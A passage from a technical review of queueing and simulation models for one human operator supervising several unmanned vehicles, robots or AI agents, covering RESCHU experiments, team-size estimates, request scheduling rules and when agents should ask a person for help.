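RESCHU allowed a more direct test. Nehme timed how long operators took to respond when a threat area appeared across a vehicle's route. Operators knew that avoiding threats was their highest priority, so a late response probably meant that they had not noticed the threat, whereas a late search could have been deliberate. Nehme divided each ten-minute session into four equal parts and compared the operator's average response time in each part with their utilization during it.

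| Team | At high utilization | At low utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | slower at 70–90% than at 60–70% | too few data |
| Middle | slower at 80–90% than at 40–70% | slower at 30–40% than at 40–70% |
| Most mixed | slower at 80–90% than at 40–70% | faster at 30–40% than at 60–70% |

All three teams responded more slowly at high utilization, although the overall effect of utilization in the uniform team was borderline (p = 0.06). At low utilization, the middle team's results fit the U shape and the most mixed team's results contradict it. Utilization was rarely low in any session, and a ten-minute session with frequent tasks is too short and busy to produce the boredom that might set in during a long, quiet shift.

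Even the slower responses at high utilization may not be due only to lost awareness. A busy operator is more likely to be in the middle of a search when a threat appears. Searches averaged about 24 seconds and varied a good deal, so at a random moment during one, an operator has about 18 seconds left on average. If operators finished the search first, and searches made up all their busy time, this alone would add 8 seconds of queue delay to the average response at 45% utilization and 15 seconds at 85%. A simulation that treats the whole response time as lost awareness could count some of that delay twice.

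Nehme also compared utilization with scores across all three teams. People at 80–90% utilization scored lower than people at 60–80%, consistent with the curve. People at 30–40% scored lower than people at 60–70%, which fits the U shape but could also have another cause: an operator who carries out fewer searches is less busy and finds fewer objects, whether or not attention has lapsed.

Donmez and colleagues replaced the assumed curve with a relation measured in the 74-person experiment, where higher utilization went with longer delays. Including this relation made the simulation more accurate, both in replicating the data and in predicting the results of other teams. It is better evidence than the tuned curve because the delays were measured, not chosen to make the output fit. They also stopped attributing the delay to lost situation awareness and called it a wait "due to operator attention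 inefficiencies". This name is more cautious, since logs record that attention came late but not why. The relation was measured and tested on a single simulator, so it may not hold for a different interface or for trained crews.

### A Navy model based on RESCHU

RESCHU also became the basis of a queueing model at the US Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center Pacific. *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Mobility Engineering in 2014, describes a modified version called RESCHU SP, in which one operator defends an oil platform with aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. Two of the model's three creators had earlier applied the same mathematics to air defence in DiVita, Morris and Osga's *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*.

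When an unknown contact appears near the platform, the operator sends a surface vessel to it. Once the vessel arrives, the operator opens a picture and decides whether the contact is a friend or an enemy. If it is an enemy, the operator sends an underwater vehicle and orders the attack when that vehicle arrives. The operator must also keep all the vehicles out of hazardous areas.

The model is a network of queues in which the operator, the software and the vehicles are all servers, and a task can pass from one to another and come back. An enemy contact joins the operator's queue four times and a friendly one twice. If a contact appears every minute on average, half of the contacts are enemies, and the operator spends ten seconds on a contact each time it joins the queue, then the average contact joins three times and takes 30 seconds. Contacts alone would keep the operator busy half of the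 time.

The model is an open queueing network, which suits contacts that keep arriving however far behind the operator falls. Because the vehicles are servers too, a contact may have to wait for a free surface vessel even when the operator is idle. The finite-source queue omits this delay because it treats vehicles only as customers. Mobility Engineering reports no comparison of the model with human operators, so the accuracy of its predicted wait times remains an open question.

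## Using simulation to predict how many vehicles one operator can handle

A fan-out equation gives the number of vehicles that would fill an operator's time, but not how much the mission gains from them. Nehme and Cummings point out that the original and revised equations both keep each vehicle's performance at a chosen acceptable level but don't measure how well the whole mission goes. A simulation can measure this because each simulated mission ends with a score. The analyst runs the mission with one vehicle, then two, and so on, until another vehicle is no longer worth adding. The simulation shows the gains and wait times for each number of vehicles, but someone still has to decide how much waiting an extra gain is worth.

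### From simulated missions to a table

Nehme used the RESCHU simulation to predict how many vehicles one operator can handle. The simulation had already reproduced the average results of people supervising five identical medium-altitude aircraft. For each team size up to seven of these aircraft, it ran 5,000 missions and recorded the number of objects correctly identified, the average time an aircraft waited for its search to begin, and the operator's utilization. The other inputs, such as search times and the switching strategy, stayed as fitted to the five-aircraft team.

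| Aircraft | Objects found | Mean wait | Objects added by the last aircraft | Wait added by the last aircraft | Added wait per added object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.0 s | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7 | 14.9 s | 3 | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 10 | 20.2 s | 3 | 5.3 s | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 12 | 28.3 s | 2 | 8.1 s | 4.1 s |
| 5 | 14 | 39.4 s | 2 | 11.1 s | 5.6 s |

A single aircraft waits 11 seconds, although it has no others to queue behind. In small teams, most of the wait is awareness delay, because the simulation assumes that an operator with little to do is slow to notice requests.

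Each added aircraft brings in fewer objects than the first one did and lengthens the wait. The second aircraft raises the number of objects by 75% and the wait by 35%, while the fifth raises the number of objects by 17% and the wait by 39%.

Nehme then ruled out every team that pushed utilization above 70%, which eliminated the teams of six and seven aircraft. They would have been poor choices anyway, since going from six to seven aircraft lengthened the wait by 32% and added only 2.5% more objects.

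The limit came from studies of other tasks, including Schmidt's model of air traffic control, and it does not apply directly to RESCHU, which measures utilization more narrowly. Operators who supervised five aircraft in the experiment averaged 70.2% utilization. Five aircraft were therefore within the limit in the simulation, but the measured average was slightly above it.

### The price of waiting

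Among the teams of one to five, more objects always came with longer waits, so no size was best on both counts. Nehme combined the two in a weighted score. Dividing each result by its largest value among the permitted teams, 14 objects and 39.4 seconds, puts both on the same scale. With the signs arranged so that higher is better, the formula is

score = (weight on objects) × objects / 14 − (weight on waiting) × wait / 39.4

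The weights add up to 1. Nehme chose 0.6 for objects and 0.4 for waiting to represent a designer who cares slightly more about objects. For four aircraft, the score is 0.6 × 12/14 − 0.4 × 28.3/39.4 = 0.514 − 0.287 = 0.227. The next table gives the scores for all five sizes under these weights and two other choices.

| Aircraft | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
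| 1 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.324 |
| 3 | **0.101** | 0.224 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.069 | **0.227** | 0.542 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.200 | **0.600** |

The same simulated missions thus give a capacity of three, four or five aircraft. Four aircraft score only slightly higher than three here because the object counts are rounded. Nehme's scores, which use unrounded counts, are 0.240 for four aircraft and 0.219 for three.

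The weights determine how much extra waiting one more object can offset. With weights of 0.6 for objects and 0.4 for wait, one object adds 0.6/14 = 0.043 to the score and one second of average wait subtracts 0.4/39.4 = 0.010, so an object offsets about 4.2 seconds. In the first table, the fourth aircraft adds 4.1 seconds of average wait per additional object, which slightly raises the score, and the fifth adds 5.6, which lowers it. With equal weights, an object offsets only 2.8 seconds, so the fourth aircraft also lowers the score. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an object offsets 11.3 seconds, so even the fifth aircraft raises the score.

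With the unrounded scores, four vehicles is the best size when the weight on objects is between about 0.55 and 0.70. Few commanders could say whether their weight is in that range. It is easier to ask them how many seconds of average waiting they would accept for one more object.

An aircraft that waits a long time completes fewer searches, so the count of objects already reflects some of the harm from waiting. The second term, which penalizes waiting separately, makes sense if waiting also does other damage, such as burning fuel or leaving the aircraft exposed. If only the objects mattered, the best team would be the largest that the utilization limit allows.

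That limit also affects the scores because it determines the largest team, which supplies the divisors 14 and 39.4. If it had also excluded five aircraft, the divisors would have come from the team of four, and the unrounded scores would have been 0.200 for four aircraft and 0.198 for three. The difference between the two leading options would have nearly disappeared, even though five aircraft would not have been chosen anyway.

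Nehme repeated the calculation for the two mixed teams, varying only the number of medium-altitude aircraft, since the underwater vehicles and the high-altitude aircraft did jobs the others could not. With the original weights, the best number for both teams was three, which the less mixed team already had. The more mixed team had two, so the recommendation was to add one, but the score for three was only 0.003 higher than the score for two. If the weight on objects had been 0.59 instead of 0.60, the recommendation would have been to leave that team unchanged.

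### An estimate based on costs

An earlier method, described in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, 2007), relates an operator's performance to the mission's complexity and costs, including the cost of the aircraft. Adding vehicles lowers the total cost at first because the team misses fewer targets, then raises it once the extra vehicles cost more to operate than the extra targets are worth. The best team size is the one with the lowest total cost.

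*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) summarises a study of how mission cost changes with the number of vehicles one operator controls. The study combined experiments on people in a simulated combat mission with simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly changes a plan at random and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Cost included fuel and other operating expenses, missed targets, and mission delays caused by a slow or inefficient operator. The researchers drew one cost curve for a perfect operator and another for a realistic one, who loses time to poor decisions, communication problems and mental load. The best range was two to four vehicles, and performance was significantly worse beyond about five.

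Nehme's table can illustrate how such a cost affects the best number of aircraft. Suppose that flying one aircraft costs as much as missing 2.5 objects. Three aircraft find 10 objects at a cost of 7.5, a net gain of 2.5. Two or four aircraft gain 2, and one or five gain 1.5, so three is best. If an aircraft costs only as much as missing one object, the net gains for one to five aircraft are 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so five is best. This method doesn't need a separate penalty for waiting, but it requires a cost for each aircraft and a value for each object found.

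In both estimates, a good team has about four vehicles. This agreement is mild evidence at most, because the missions, vehicles and prices were all different. The answer is also better given as a range, because the scores in the 0.6 and 0.4 column differ too little between three and five aircraft to justify the precision of a single number.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also compared the largest numbers of vehicles that operators had handled in seven studies of drones, missiles and air traffic control. In every study, an autopilot or its equivalent did the flying. Operators who also had to navigate, or to manage the mission without much help, handled one or two vehicles. When the software planned routes and recommended actions for the operator to approve, the number was about four or five. It reached eight to twelve only when the software did the navigating or acted unless the operator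 vetoed it. In a simulation like Nehme's, changing how much the software does would alter the rate and length of the requests, and so change the whole table.

Most of those studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, so the team wanted a measurable cost instead. Their table lists five vehicles as the most an operator could control in their own combat mission, but their cost curve favours assigning two to four.

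### Testing the recommended teams on people

Nehme tested two of the recommendations in a new experiment with the same interface. Fourteen people supervised four medium-altitude aircraft instead of five, and 17 supervised the most mixed team with a third medium-altitude aircraft added. The analysis compared the first group with the 26 people who had supervised the original five aircraft, and the second with the 23 who had supervised the original mixed team. Each comparison is therefore between different people who took part at different times.

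| Change | Team of five cut to four: predicted | Measured | Mixed team with one aircraft added: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found | −1.6 | +1.5 | about +2 | +1.5 |
| Utilization, percentage points | −8.6 | −5.3 | small change | +2.35 |
| Mean wait | −11.9 s | −19.7 s | +9.0 s | +9.4 s |

Cutting the team from five aircraft to four shortened the wait and lowered utilization, and both changes were statistically significant. The predictions for both were in the right direction and within the 95% confidence intervals. Operators were also predicted to find 1.6 fewer objects with four aircraft, but they found 15.1 on average, against 13.6 with five. This increase was not significant, so it does not establish that a smaller team finds more. But the published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 fewer objects to 3.9 more, which excludes the predicted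 loss.

Nehme concludes that the simulation accurately predicted the benefits of the change, which is fair for waiting and utilization. Comparing the levels as well as the changes shows the errors more clearly. For four aircraft, the simulated wait was 28.3 seconds and the measured wait 28.2. The simulated change in wait was wrong because the simulated wait for five aircraft, the team that had supplied the data, was 39.4 seconds and the measured wait 47.9. For objects, the simulation was close for five aircraft, with 14 against a measured 13.6, but too low for four, with 12 against 15.1.

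Nehme attributes the error to the time between searches. With one fewer aircraft, each remaining aircraft needed its next search sooner than the simulation assumed, which kept the operators busier and let them find more objects. Presumably, with less competition for areas, aircraft could more often fly to a nearby one. For the mixed team, the experiment included an extra area to search so that adding an aircraft would not change these times. Operators with four aircraft may also have searched more carefully because they were less rushed, but the experiment did not test this.

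The weighted score trades off objects against waiting. If real operators do at least as well on both with four aircraft as with five, then four is at least as good under any weights, and the table's last row would be an artefact of assuming that flight times do not depend on the number of aircraft. Crandall and Cummings had found a similar dependence on team size in the search-and-rescue game, where robots in larger teams went longer without attention.

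The forecast for the mixed team was closer. The extra 1.5 objects narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and neither the rise in waiting nor the rise in utilization was significant. Nehme takes this as support for a design meant to find more objects without much effect on anything else. But the measured wait rose from about 25 seconds to 34.5, almost the same increase the simulation had predicted. With 17 people in the new group and large differences between them, a real increase of nine seconds could easily fail to reach significance. The result is better evidence that the forecast was accurate than that the extra aircraft had no effect on waiting or utilization.

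### Changing the interface instead of the team

Removing an aircraft is cheap to try. Developing new software is expensive, so a forecast of its value is worth more. Nehme simulated three changes to the interface for the team of identical aircraft:

- software that helps locate the object, cutting the average search by five seconds, or about a fifth
- a sound that announces an aircraft's arrival, so that the operator responds five seconds sooner
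- advice to start waiting searches before choosing better destinations for other aircraft, the reverse of the usual order

The simulation covered team sizes from one to seven, with each of the three changes either present or absent, which made 7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 56 designs. Each design was simulated for 5,000 missions, or 280,000 in all, far more than anyone could run with human operators.

| Change | Effect on objects found | Effect on waiting |
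|---|---|---|
| Shorter searches | more objects in larger teams | shorter in larger teams |
| Faster notice | minimal | shorter in small teams |
| Searches first | minimal | shorter in larger teams |

Shorter searches were the only change that helped on both counts. In a small team, the operator has time to spare, and the number of objects depends mainly on how quickly the aircraft reach new areas. In a large team, the operator's time is the bottleneck, so any time saved goes to the next aircraft in line. Shorter searches also brought utilization with six aircraft below 70%, which made six a permitted team size.

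Noticing waiting vehicles sooner helped small teams because awareness delay makes up most of their waiting. This depends partly on the low end of the awareness curve, for which the evidence was mixed. Small teams also benefit more because a lapse in attention adds less waiting time in large teams, where the operator is often too busy to respond anyway. In the earlier finite-source example, with 300 seconds of neglect time and 60 of service, removing a 60-second lapse shortens a drone's total wait by 59 seconds in a fleet of two, 45 in a fleet of six and 16 in a fleet of ten. An alarm is therefore likely to help most when an operator has few vehicles, even if boredom does not slow operators' responses.

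The gain from serving searches first calls for more caution because the simulation measured only how long aircraft waited for a search. Moving searches to the front of the line shortens that wait almost by definition. Aircraft then wait longer for a better destination, but those waits affect the results only by changing later flights. The number of objects found hardly changed, which suggests that the new order mostly shifted waiting from searches to destination requests.

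Each of the three changes improved at least one result and worsened neither, so the simulation alone gives no reason to reject any of them. Nehme notes that a designer would have to add a measure of cost or risk. Operators may ignore the suggested order under pressure, and an order that works in one mission may not suit another. Recognition software may not save the five seconds, since people need some minimum time to judge an image. An alert may not make anyone respond faster. The follow-up experiment tested only the team sizes, so the forecasts for the three interface changes remain untested on people.

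### Finding the cause of long waits

A simulation can also show where an existing system loses time. In the team of five, the simulated wait was 39.5 seconds, of which Nehme attributes 28% to awareness delay and 72%, or about 28 seconds, to queue delay. Changing one input at a time then showed how much each contributed to the queue:

| Change to the team of five | Reduction in queue delay |
|---|---|
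| Searches take half as long | 71% |
| Time between an aircraft's searches doubles | 47% |
| One aircraft fewer | 40% |
| Searches come before new destinations | 32% |

Nehme concludes that long searches are the main cause of the waits, but this ranking depends on the size of each change. Halving the search time is a 50% change, which may be more than any interface can deliver. Removing one aircraft of five is only a 20% change, and it had a larger effect relative to its size. Nehme suggests comparing normalised sensitivities, which would show the effect of the same percentage change in each input.

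Separating the two delays also prevents the common mistake of reading a cut in queue delay as an equal cut in the whole wait. A 32% cut in queue delay shortens the whole wait by only about 23% if the awareness delay stays the same. The thesis's abstract mentions cutting average waits by 30%. The closest published result for a single change is the step from five aircraft to four, which cut waits by 28% in the simulation and 41% in the follow-up experiment. That step required no new technology, but it left the operator with one fewer aircraft.

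### Vehicles that need different amounts of time

The results for mixed teams suggested another design limit. In the follow-up experiment, operators of the enlarged mixed team were less busy than operators of four identical aircraft (56% utilization against 65%), but their vehicles waited longer on average (34.5 seconds against 28.2). The difference in waiting was far from significant (p = 0.46), so it only gave Nehme a hypothesis to simulate, which was that vehicles wait longer when some need much longer services than others.

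To isolate this effect, Nehme simulated three aircraft that were identical except in their average search time. One kept the original average, the second took longer by a set percentage, and the third took less time by the same percentage. The average over the three stayed constant, and so did utilization. Nehme raised the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and simulated 5,000 missions at each step.

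Beyond 40%, the average wait and its variance differed clearly from their original levels. At 40%, the three aircraft needed 17, 28 and 39 seconds per service. Nehme concludes, as a rule of thumb, that the mission suffers once the longest average service time is more than about twice the shortest.

The rule concerns differences between vehicles, not the ordinary variation from one search to the next, which was present throughout. It also makes the boundary look sharper than it probably is, because the harm grows smoothly and becomes large enough to see at about 40%. In the open queue, waiting time is proportional to the average of the squared service times. If three aircraft send requests equally often and their average service times are 0.6, 1 and 1.4 times the original, the average square is (0.36 + 1 + 1.96) / 3 = 1.11 times the original, so the wait is 11% longer. The wait is 3% longer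 at a 20% difference, 24% longer at 60%, and 67% longer at 100%. The effect would be weaker in a small team, because its queue cannot grow long.

In an earlier simulation, Nehme and Cummings found that switching from identical to mixed vehicles could improve performance under some operator strategies, provided the new vehicles left the operator less busy. A slow underwater vehicle that rarely needs attention can be easier to add to a team than another aircraft, even if each of its requests takes longer. When a mission requires vehicles with very different service times, Nehme recommends keeping utilization at about 60 to 70% and having the interface limit operators' choice of what to serve next, so that waits vary less between operators.

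## Reducing delay by reordering requests and sharing operators

Suppose two drones are waiting, and one needs 60 seconds of the operator's time while the other needs 20. The average wait is 30 seconds if the long request goes first (0 and 60) but 10 seconds if the short one does (0 and 20). The better order requires no extra effort from the operator, so researchers have tried to compute good orders and build them into software. Others have looked for ways to keep requests out of the line or have several operators share it.

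### First come, priority and shortest first

Serving requests in order of arrival needs no information about them. A priority rule shifts waiting from urgent requests to the others. In the open queue at 80% utilization with exponential service times averaging a minute, a request waits 240 seconds on average. Now let half of the requests be urgent. An urgent request waits an average of 48 seconds for the current service to end, because the operator is busy 80% of the time and then has a mean of 60 seconds left. It also waits for the urgent requests already in line. By Little's law, these hold 0.4 seconds of work for every second that urgent requests wait. So

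urgent wait = 48 + 0.4 × urgent wait, which gives 80 seconds

Urgent requests take as long to serve as the others, so the overall average wait stays at 240 seconds and ordinary requests wait 400 seconds. If only one request in ten is urgent, the urgent ones wait 52 seconds and the rest wait 261. Priority therefore adds little delay for ordinary requests when few requests are urgent, and it has no effect if the interface marks every request as urgent.

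Serving the shortest requests first lowers the average wait. Suppose again that half of all services take 10 seconds and half take 110, at 80% utilization. In order of arrival, every request waits 203 seconds on average. If the short ones go first, they wait 44 seconds on average and the long ones 218, so the average over all requests falls to 131. The long requests wait only 15 seconds longer because the short ones that overtake them take 10 seconds each.

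Vehicles also differ in how much a second of waiting costs. Take two neighbours in line. If the operator serves the first one first, the second waits for the length of the first service, and the other way round. Comparing the two costs shows that the operator should serve the request with the highest value of

cost per second of waiting / service time

Under Smith's rule, from 1956, each vehicle's score is the points it loses per second of waiting divided by the seconds needed to serve it, and the operator serves the highest score first. A drone that loses 3 points per second and needs 60 seconds scores 0.05, and one that loses 2 points per second and needs 20 seconds scores 0.1. Serving the second drone first loses 60 points to waiting, against 120 for the other order. If all waiting vehicles lose points at the same rate, the rule reduces to serving the shortest request first. Mau and Dolan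 also aimed to minimise robots' downtime when they studied schedules for one person supervising several robots in 2006.

The rule can fail if the operator doesn't know how long a request will take before opening it, or if the harm from waiting doesn't grow at a constant rate. Deadlines cause the second problem. Suppose identifying a hostile contact takes 60 seconds, earns 5 points and must be finished within 100 seconds, while a routine photograph takes 50 seconds, earns 1 point and must be finished within 60. An operator who takes the photograph first because it has the earlier deadline finishes the contact at 110 seconds, too late, and earns 1 point, while one who identifies the contact first earns 5.

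### Computing the operator's next move

People often choose badly among such tasks. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, cite 1978 work in which Thomas Sheridan and Kamil Tulga found that people could not work out the best scheduling rule. Crandall's team saw something similar among 16 people playing the search-and-rescue game. Scores were lower with eight robots than with six, although operators could have left two of the eight outside the building. Only three people did so. Most sent too many robots in and then spent the last minute trying to get them out, often without an object.

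Crandall and colleagues used their replay simulation to compute a better order. They sorted robots by state, such as waiting for a destination or ready to pick up an object, and looked for the best ranking of those states in each minute of the game. Robots that were making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible rankings per minute and about 110 billion combinations over the eight minutes. They searched these for the highest simulated score with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them at random. The best set of rankings it found gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted more than one extra object per game, fewer than half as many lost robots, and a score almost three points higher.

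Twelve new people then played with eight robots and three versions of the interface. In the manual version, they chose robots themselves. The guided version highlighted the robots with the highest computed rank, and the automatic version picked a robot whenever they pressed a button.

The predictions were wrong at first because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average search for a city from 20 seconds to 15. After the researchers corrected for this, the simulation still predicted too many objects. Operators in the automatic version took 1.6 seconds longer per interaction than those in the original study, partly because they had not chosen the robot and had to work out what it was doing. With the longer times as input, the predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals. The simulation had assumed that changing the order of requests would not change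 the interactions themselves, much as the RESCHU forecast assumed that operators keep their habits when their vehicles change.

Average scores were higher when operators made their own choices than when the computer chose for them, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.61). The analysis treated the 36 games as independent although each person had played all three versions, which made a real difference harder to detect. The experiment therefore does not establish that operators do better choosing for themselves, but it gives no sign that the computer's order helped.

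Eight of the 12 operators ranked the automatic version last, and many were frustrated that they could not serve the robot they wanted. Eight preferred the guided version, in which their choices matched the recommendations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in the manual version and 30% for random choices. Three quarters thought the recommendations were not ideal or not important, though several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they would have missed. The automatic version did lower reported workload. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators but leave the decision to them, since any model will sometimes be wrong.

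### Robots that may recover by themselves

Smith's rule assumes that a waiting vehicle stays as it is until the operator comes, but some robots free themselves, and others get stuck again soon after a rescue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes how Dahiya and colleagues (2022) treated this as a restless-bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player chooses which of several slot machines to play, and in a restless one, the machines change even while nobody plays them. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions for using an index that Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. The index gives each robot a score that depends only on its own state, and the operator helps the robot with the highest score.

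The score is a price. Imagine charging for every minute of the operator's time, and raise the charge until helping a robot is only just worthwhile. For a robot that is either running or stuck, and that loses one point per minute while stuck, this price is

index = (q − s) / (f + s)

Here q is the chance per minute that a stuck robot gets free with help, s is the chance that it gets free without help, and f is the chance that a running robot gets stuck.

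| Robot | Average run before it gets stuck | Average time to free it with help | Average time to free itself | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 2 min | never | 5 |
| B | 10 min | 2 min | 5 min | 1 |
| C | 2 min | 2 min | never | 1 |

Robots A, B and C each take two minutes to rescue and lose the same amount per minute, so Smith's rule ranks them equally. The index ranks A far ahead because two minutes of help yields ten minutes of running from A but only two from C, and B would have recovered without help. An experienced supervisor who gives a robot time to free itself applies the same logic without calculating the index.

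The method needs good estimates of these probabilities. It also assumes that each robot can be scored without considering what the others need, which does not hold when robots can choose whether to ask for help.

### Schedules made in advance

If robots can finish every task alone and the operator only speeds them up, software can schedule the operator's help before the mission starts. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) looked for the schedule that lets the last robot finish soonest. In their model, the operator can steer one robot at a time and cannot take over a task that has already begun.

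The table shows a small case with two robots, each with two tasks in a fixed order.

| Robot | First task, alone | First task, with help | Second task, alone | Second task, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min | 10 min | 40 min | 25 min |
| B | 15 min | 15 min | 35 min | 12 min |

Without help, A finishes after 60 minutes and B after 50. A planner that always gives the slowest robot the help that saves it the most time would assign the operator to A's second task, from minute 20 to minute 45. B is then the slowest, at 50 minutes, but helping it would push the overall finish past minute 50. If the operator helped B after A was done, B would finish at 57, and if the operator helped B first, A would not finish until 52.

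The solution is to help A with its first task too, although A is no longer the slowest robot. The operator then finishes helping A at minute 35, and B, which has been idle for 20 minutes, finishes at minute 47. This is still earlier than B would have finished without help. Total waiting is therefore a poor measure of a schedule when only the finishing time matters.

Cai and colleagues proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solver took about five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. Their method, which alternates between taking the biggest saving and removing blockages like the one above, took less than a hundredth of a second on the small cases they timed. In more than 90% of the cases where they could compare it with the optimum, the last robot's return time was within 5% of the best possible. Missions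 without any help took 21% longer than the optimum on average. The method improved on simpler ones by 6 to 10%, and the improvement shrank as the number of robots grew because the operator had less time for each.

These were all numerical simulations in which task times were known exactly. In a real mission, a task that runs late changes when the operator is free for every later task. Cai and colleagues list imperfect information and replanning during the mission as future work.

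### Vehicles that decide whether to ask

Vehicles can also shorten the queue by not joining it. In 1969 the economist Pinhas Naor analysed customers who see the length of a queue before deciding whether to join. Suppose that an operator's help is worth 10 points to a vehicle, waiting for service costs 2 points a minute and each service takes a minute. The vehicle loses nothing by joining if no more than five others are ahead of it. This threshold ignores the delay the vehicle causes to those that arrive later.

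In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, robots learn when to join the queue for an operator so that the team waits less overall. Five simulated boats visited 30 places to monitor water. A boat that did not ask for help failed with a probability of 0.9 if its battery was low, 0.4 if it was crossing a dangerous area, and 0.2 if it was about to lose its connection. Failures took the operator extra time to fix. Over more than 4,000 simulated missions, the boats learned by trial and error whether to join the queue in each situation.

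Boats with access to the queue length waited 40% less than boats with access only to their own state. They also cut the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with boats that always joined the queue and got help in order of arrival, and they did better than a shortest-first queue. A single program that tracked the state of every boat did slightly worse than the five separate learners because it had over a million situations to learn about.

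The size of the gain depends on the setting. Problems arose at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time and the operator could clear 0.27, so the queue was near capacity, where keeping a request out of it saves the most time. The simulation also had no human operators, and a failed boat lost only time. If failure meant losing the boat, a policy that lets one boat in five fail rather than ask for help would be much harder to justify.

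### Agents that can look for the answer themselves

The same question arises when one person runs several AI agents that each need a decision, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. Wang and colleagues model agents that can ask the person, search old records for the answer, or work on parts of the task that do not depend on it. The agents can also keep searching after asking and withdraw the question if they find the answer.

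A search is worth making as long as its chance of success, multiplied by what success would save, exceeds its cost. For an agent that has already asked and has no other work, the condition is

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / chance that the person is available) > cost of a search

Suppose an answer from the person and a period of delay each cost 1, the person is available half the time, and a search costs 0.1. A successful search then saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. Suppose also that the records contain the answer with probability 0.6, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer, and after five failures the next search has about a 0.022 chance of success. Its expected saving is about 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 it costs, so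 the agent should stop searching and wait.

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask a person sooner. The agent can do that work while the person thinks about the question, so it loses little time by waiting, whereas a search would take time away from the work. In one of their examples, giving the agent one more unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 50% to 75%. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its performance.

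They also prove that no score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, task B's answer is probably not in the records, and task C's answer is certainly not.

| Questions waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first | Expected cost if the person answers C first |
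|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person answers A first because it is more urgent. When C is also waiting, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for the person. It is better to answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C.

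Computing the best choice exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve each pair of tasks exactly and add up how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. When both tasks in a pair can only wait for the person, this amount is the smaller delay penalty divided by the probability that the person is available. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, the amount is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

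In 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than asking about everything and 29% lower than searching once before asking. It was only 1.1% lower than that of agents that weighed their own costs carefully but ignored each other. That difference grew to 12% in batches of 48 tasks, so coordination matters most when many agents share one person. The method is sensitive to bad estimates of the person's availability. When the estimate was 0.2 too low, the agents that ignored each other did better on average.

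In a further test, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers and a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the method saved 11% compared with agents that ignored each other, close to the 9% predicted by the mathematical model. The standard deviation of the saving across the ten batches was 27 percentage points. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the method saved nothing. The agents never mistook a wrong document for the right one, so the test did not cover cases where an agent acts on an outdated answer it finds.

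### Holding work back

All the methods so far assume that an operator works equally well at any workload. If people slow down after a long busy stretch, giving them the next task at once can reduce the number they finish. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, analysed an operator whose service time depends on recent utilization, which rises during work and decays during rest. They cite their own earlier experiment, in which service times followed a U-shaped curve. Their policy holds every new task until recent utilization has fallen below a threshold, without dropping any.

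Suppose a task takes 40 seconds when an operator's recent utilization is 50%, and the time rises along a parabola to 80 seconds at 0% and 100%. Suppose also that recent utilization adjusts with a time constant of 300 seconds. An operator who never pauses ends up at 100% and finishes 45 tasks an hour. If the software releases a task only when recent utilization has fallen to 69%, each task takes 46 seconds and is followed by a rest of about 18 seconds, so the operator finishes 56 tasks an hour.

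Savla and Frazzoli proved that no release policy can keep up with a faster stream of tasks than a threshold policy can. The proof covers identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, and it applies to how many tasks the operator can handle, not how long each one waits. A threshold helps only if people slow down steeply enough at high utilization; otherwise, the best policy is to release every task immediately.

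*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* applies its rest rule to a simulated operator who judges images from four regions. The operator rests when recent utilization passes 85% and resumes when it falls to 70%, which takes 19 units with the example's time constant of 100 units. The assumed delay before the operator starts judging an image is about 9 units at 85% utilization and 1 at 70%, so the rest takes longer than the time it saves on the next task. If each task keeps the operator busy for 30 units, the total time saved makes up for the rest on the third task. The team tested this only in simulation and called an experiment the obvious next step.

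When there is too much work for any order or pace, the remaining option is to drop some. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) gives an example with ten tasks and 30 seconds. The expected reward for spending t seconds on a task is

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − t))

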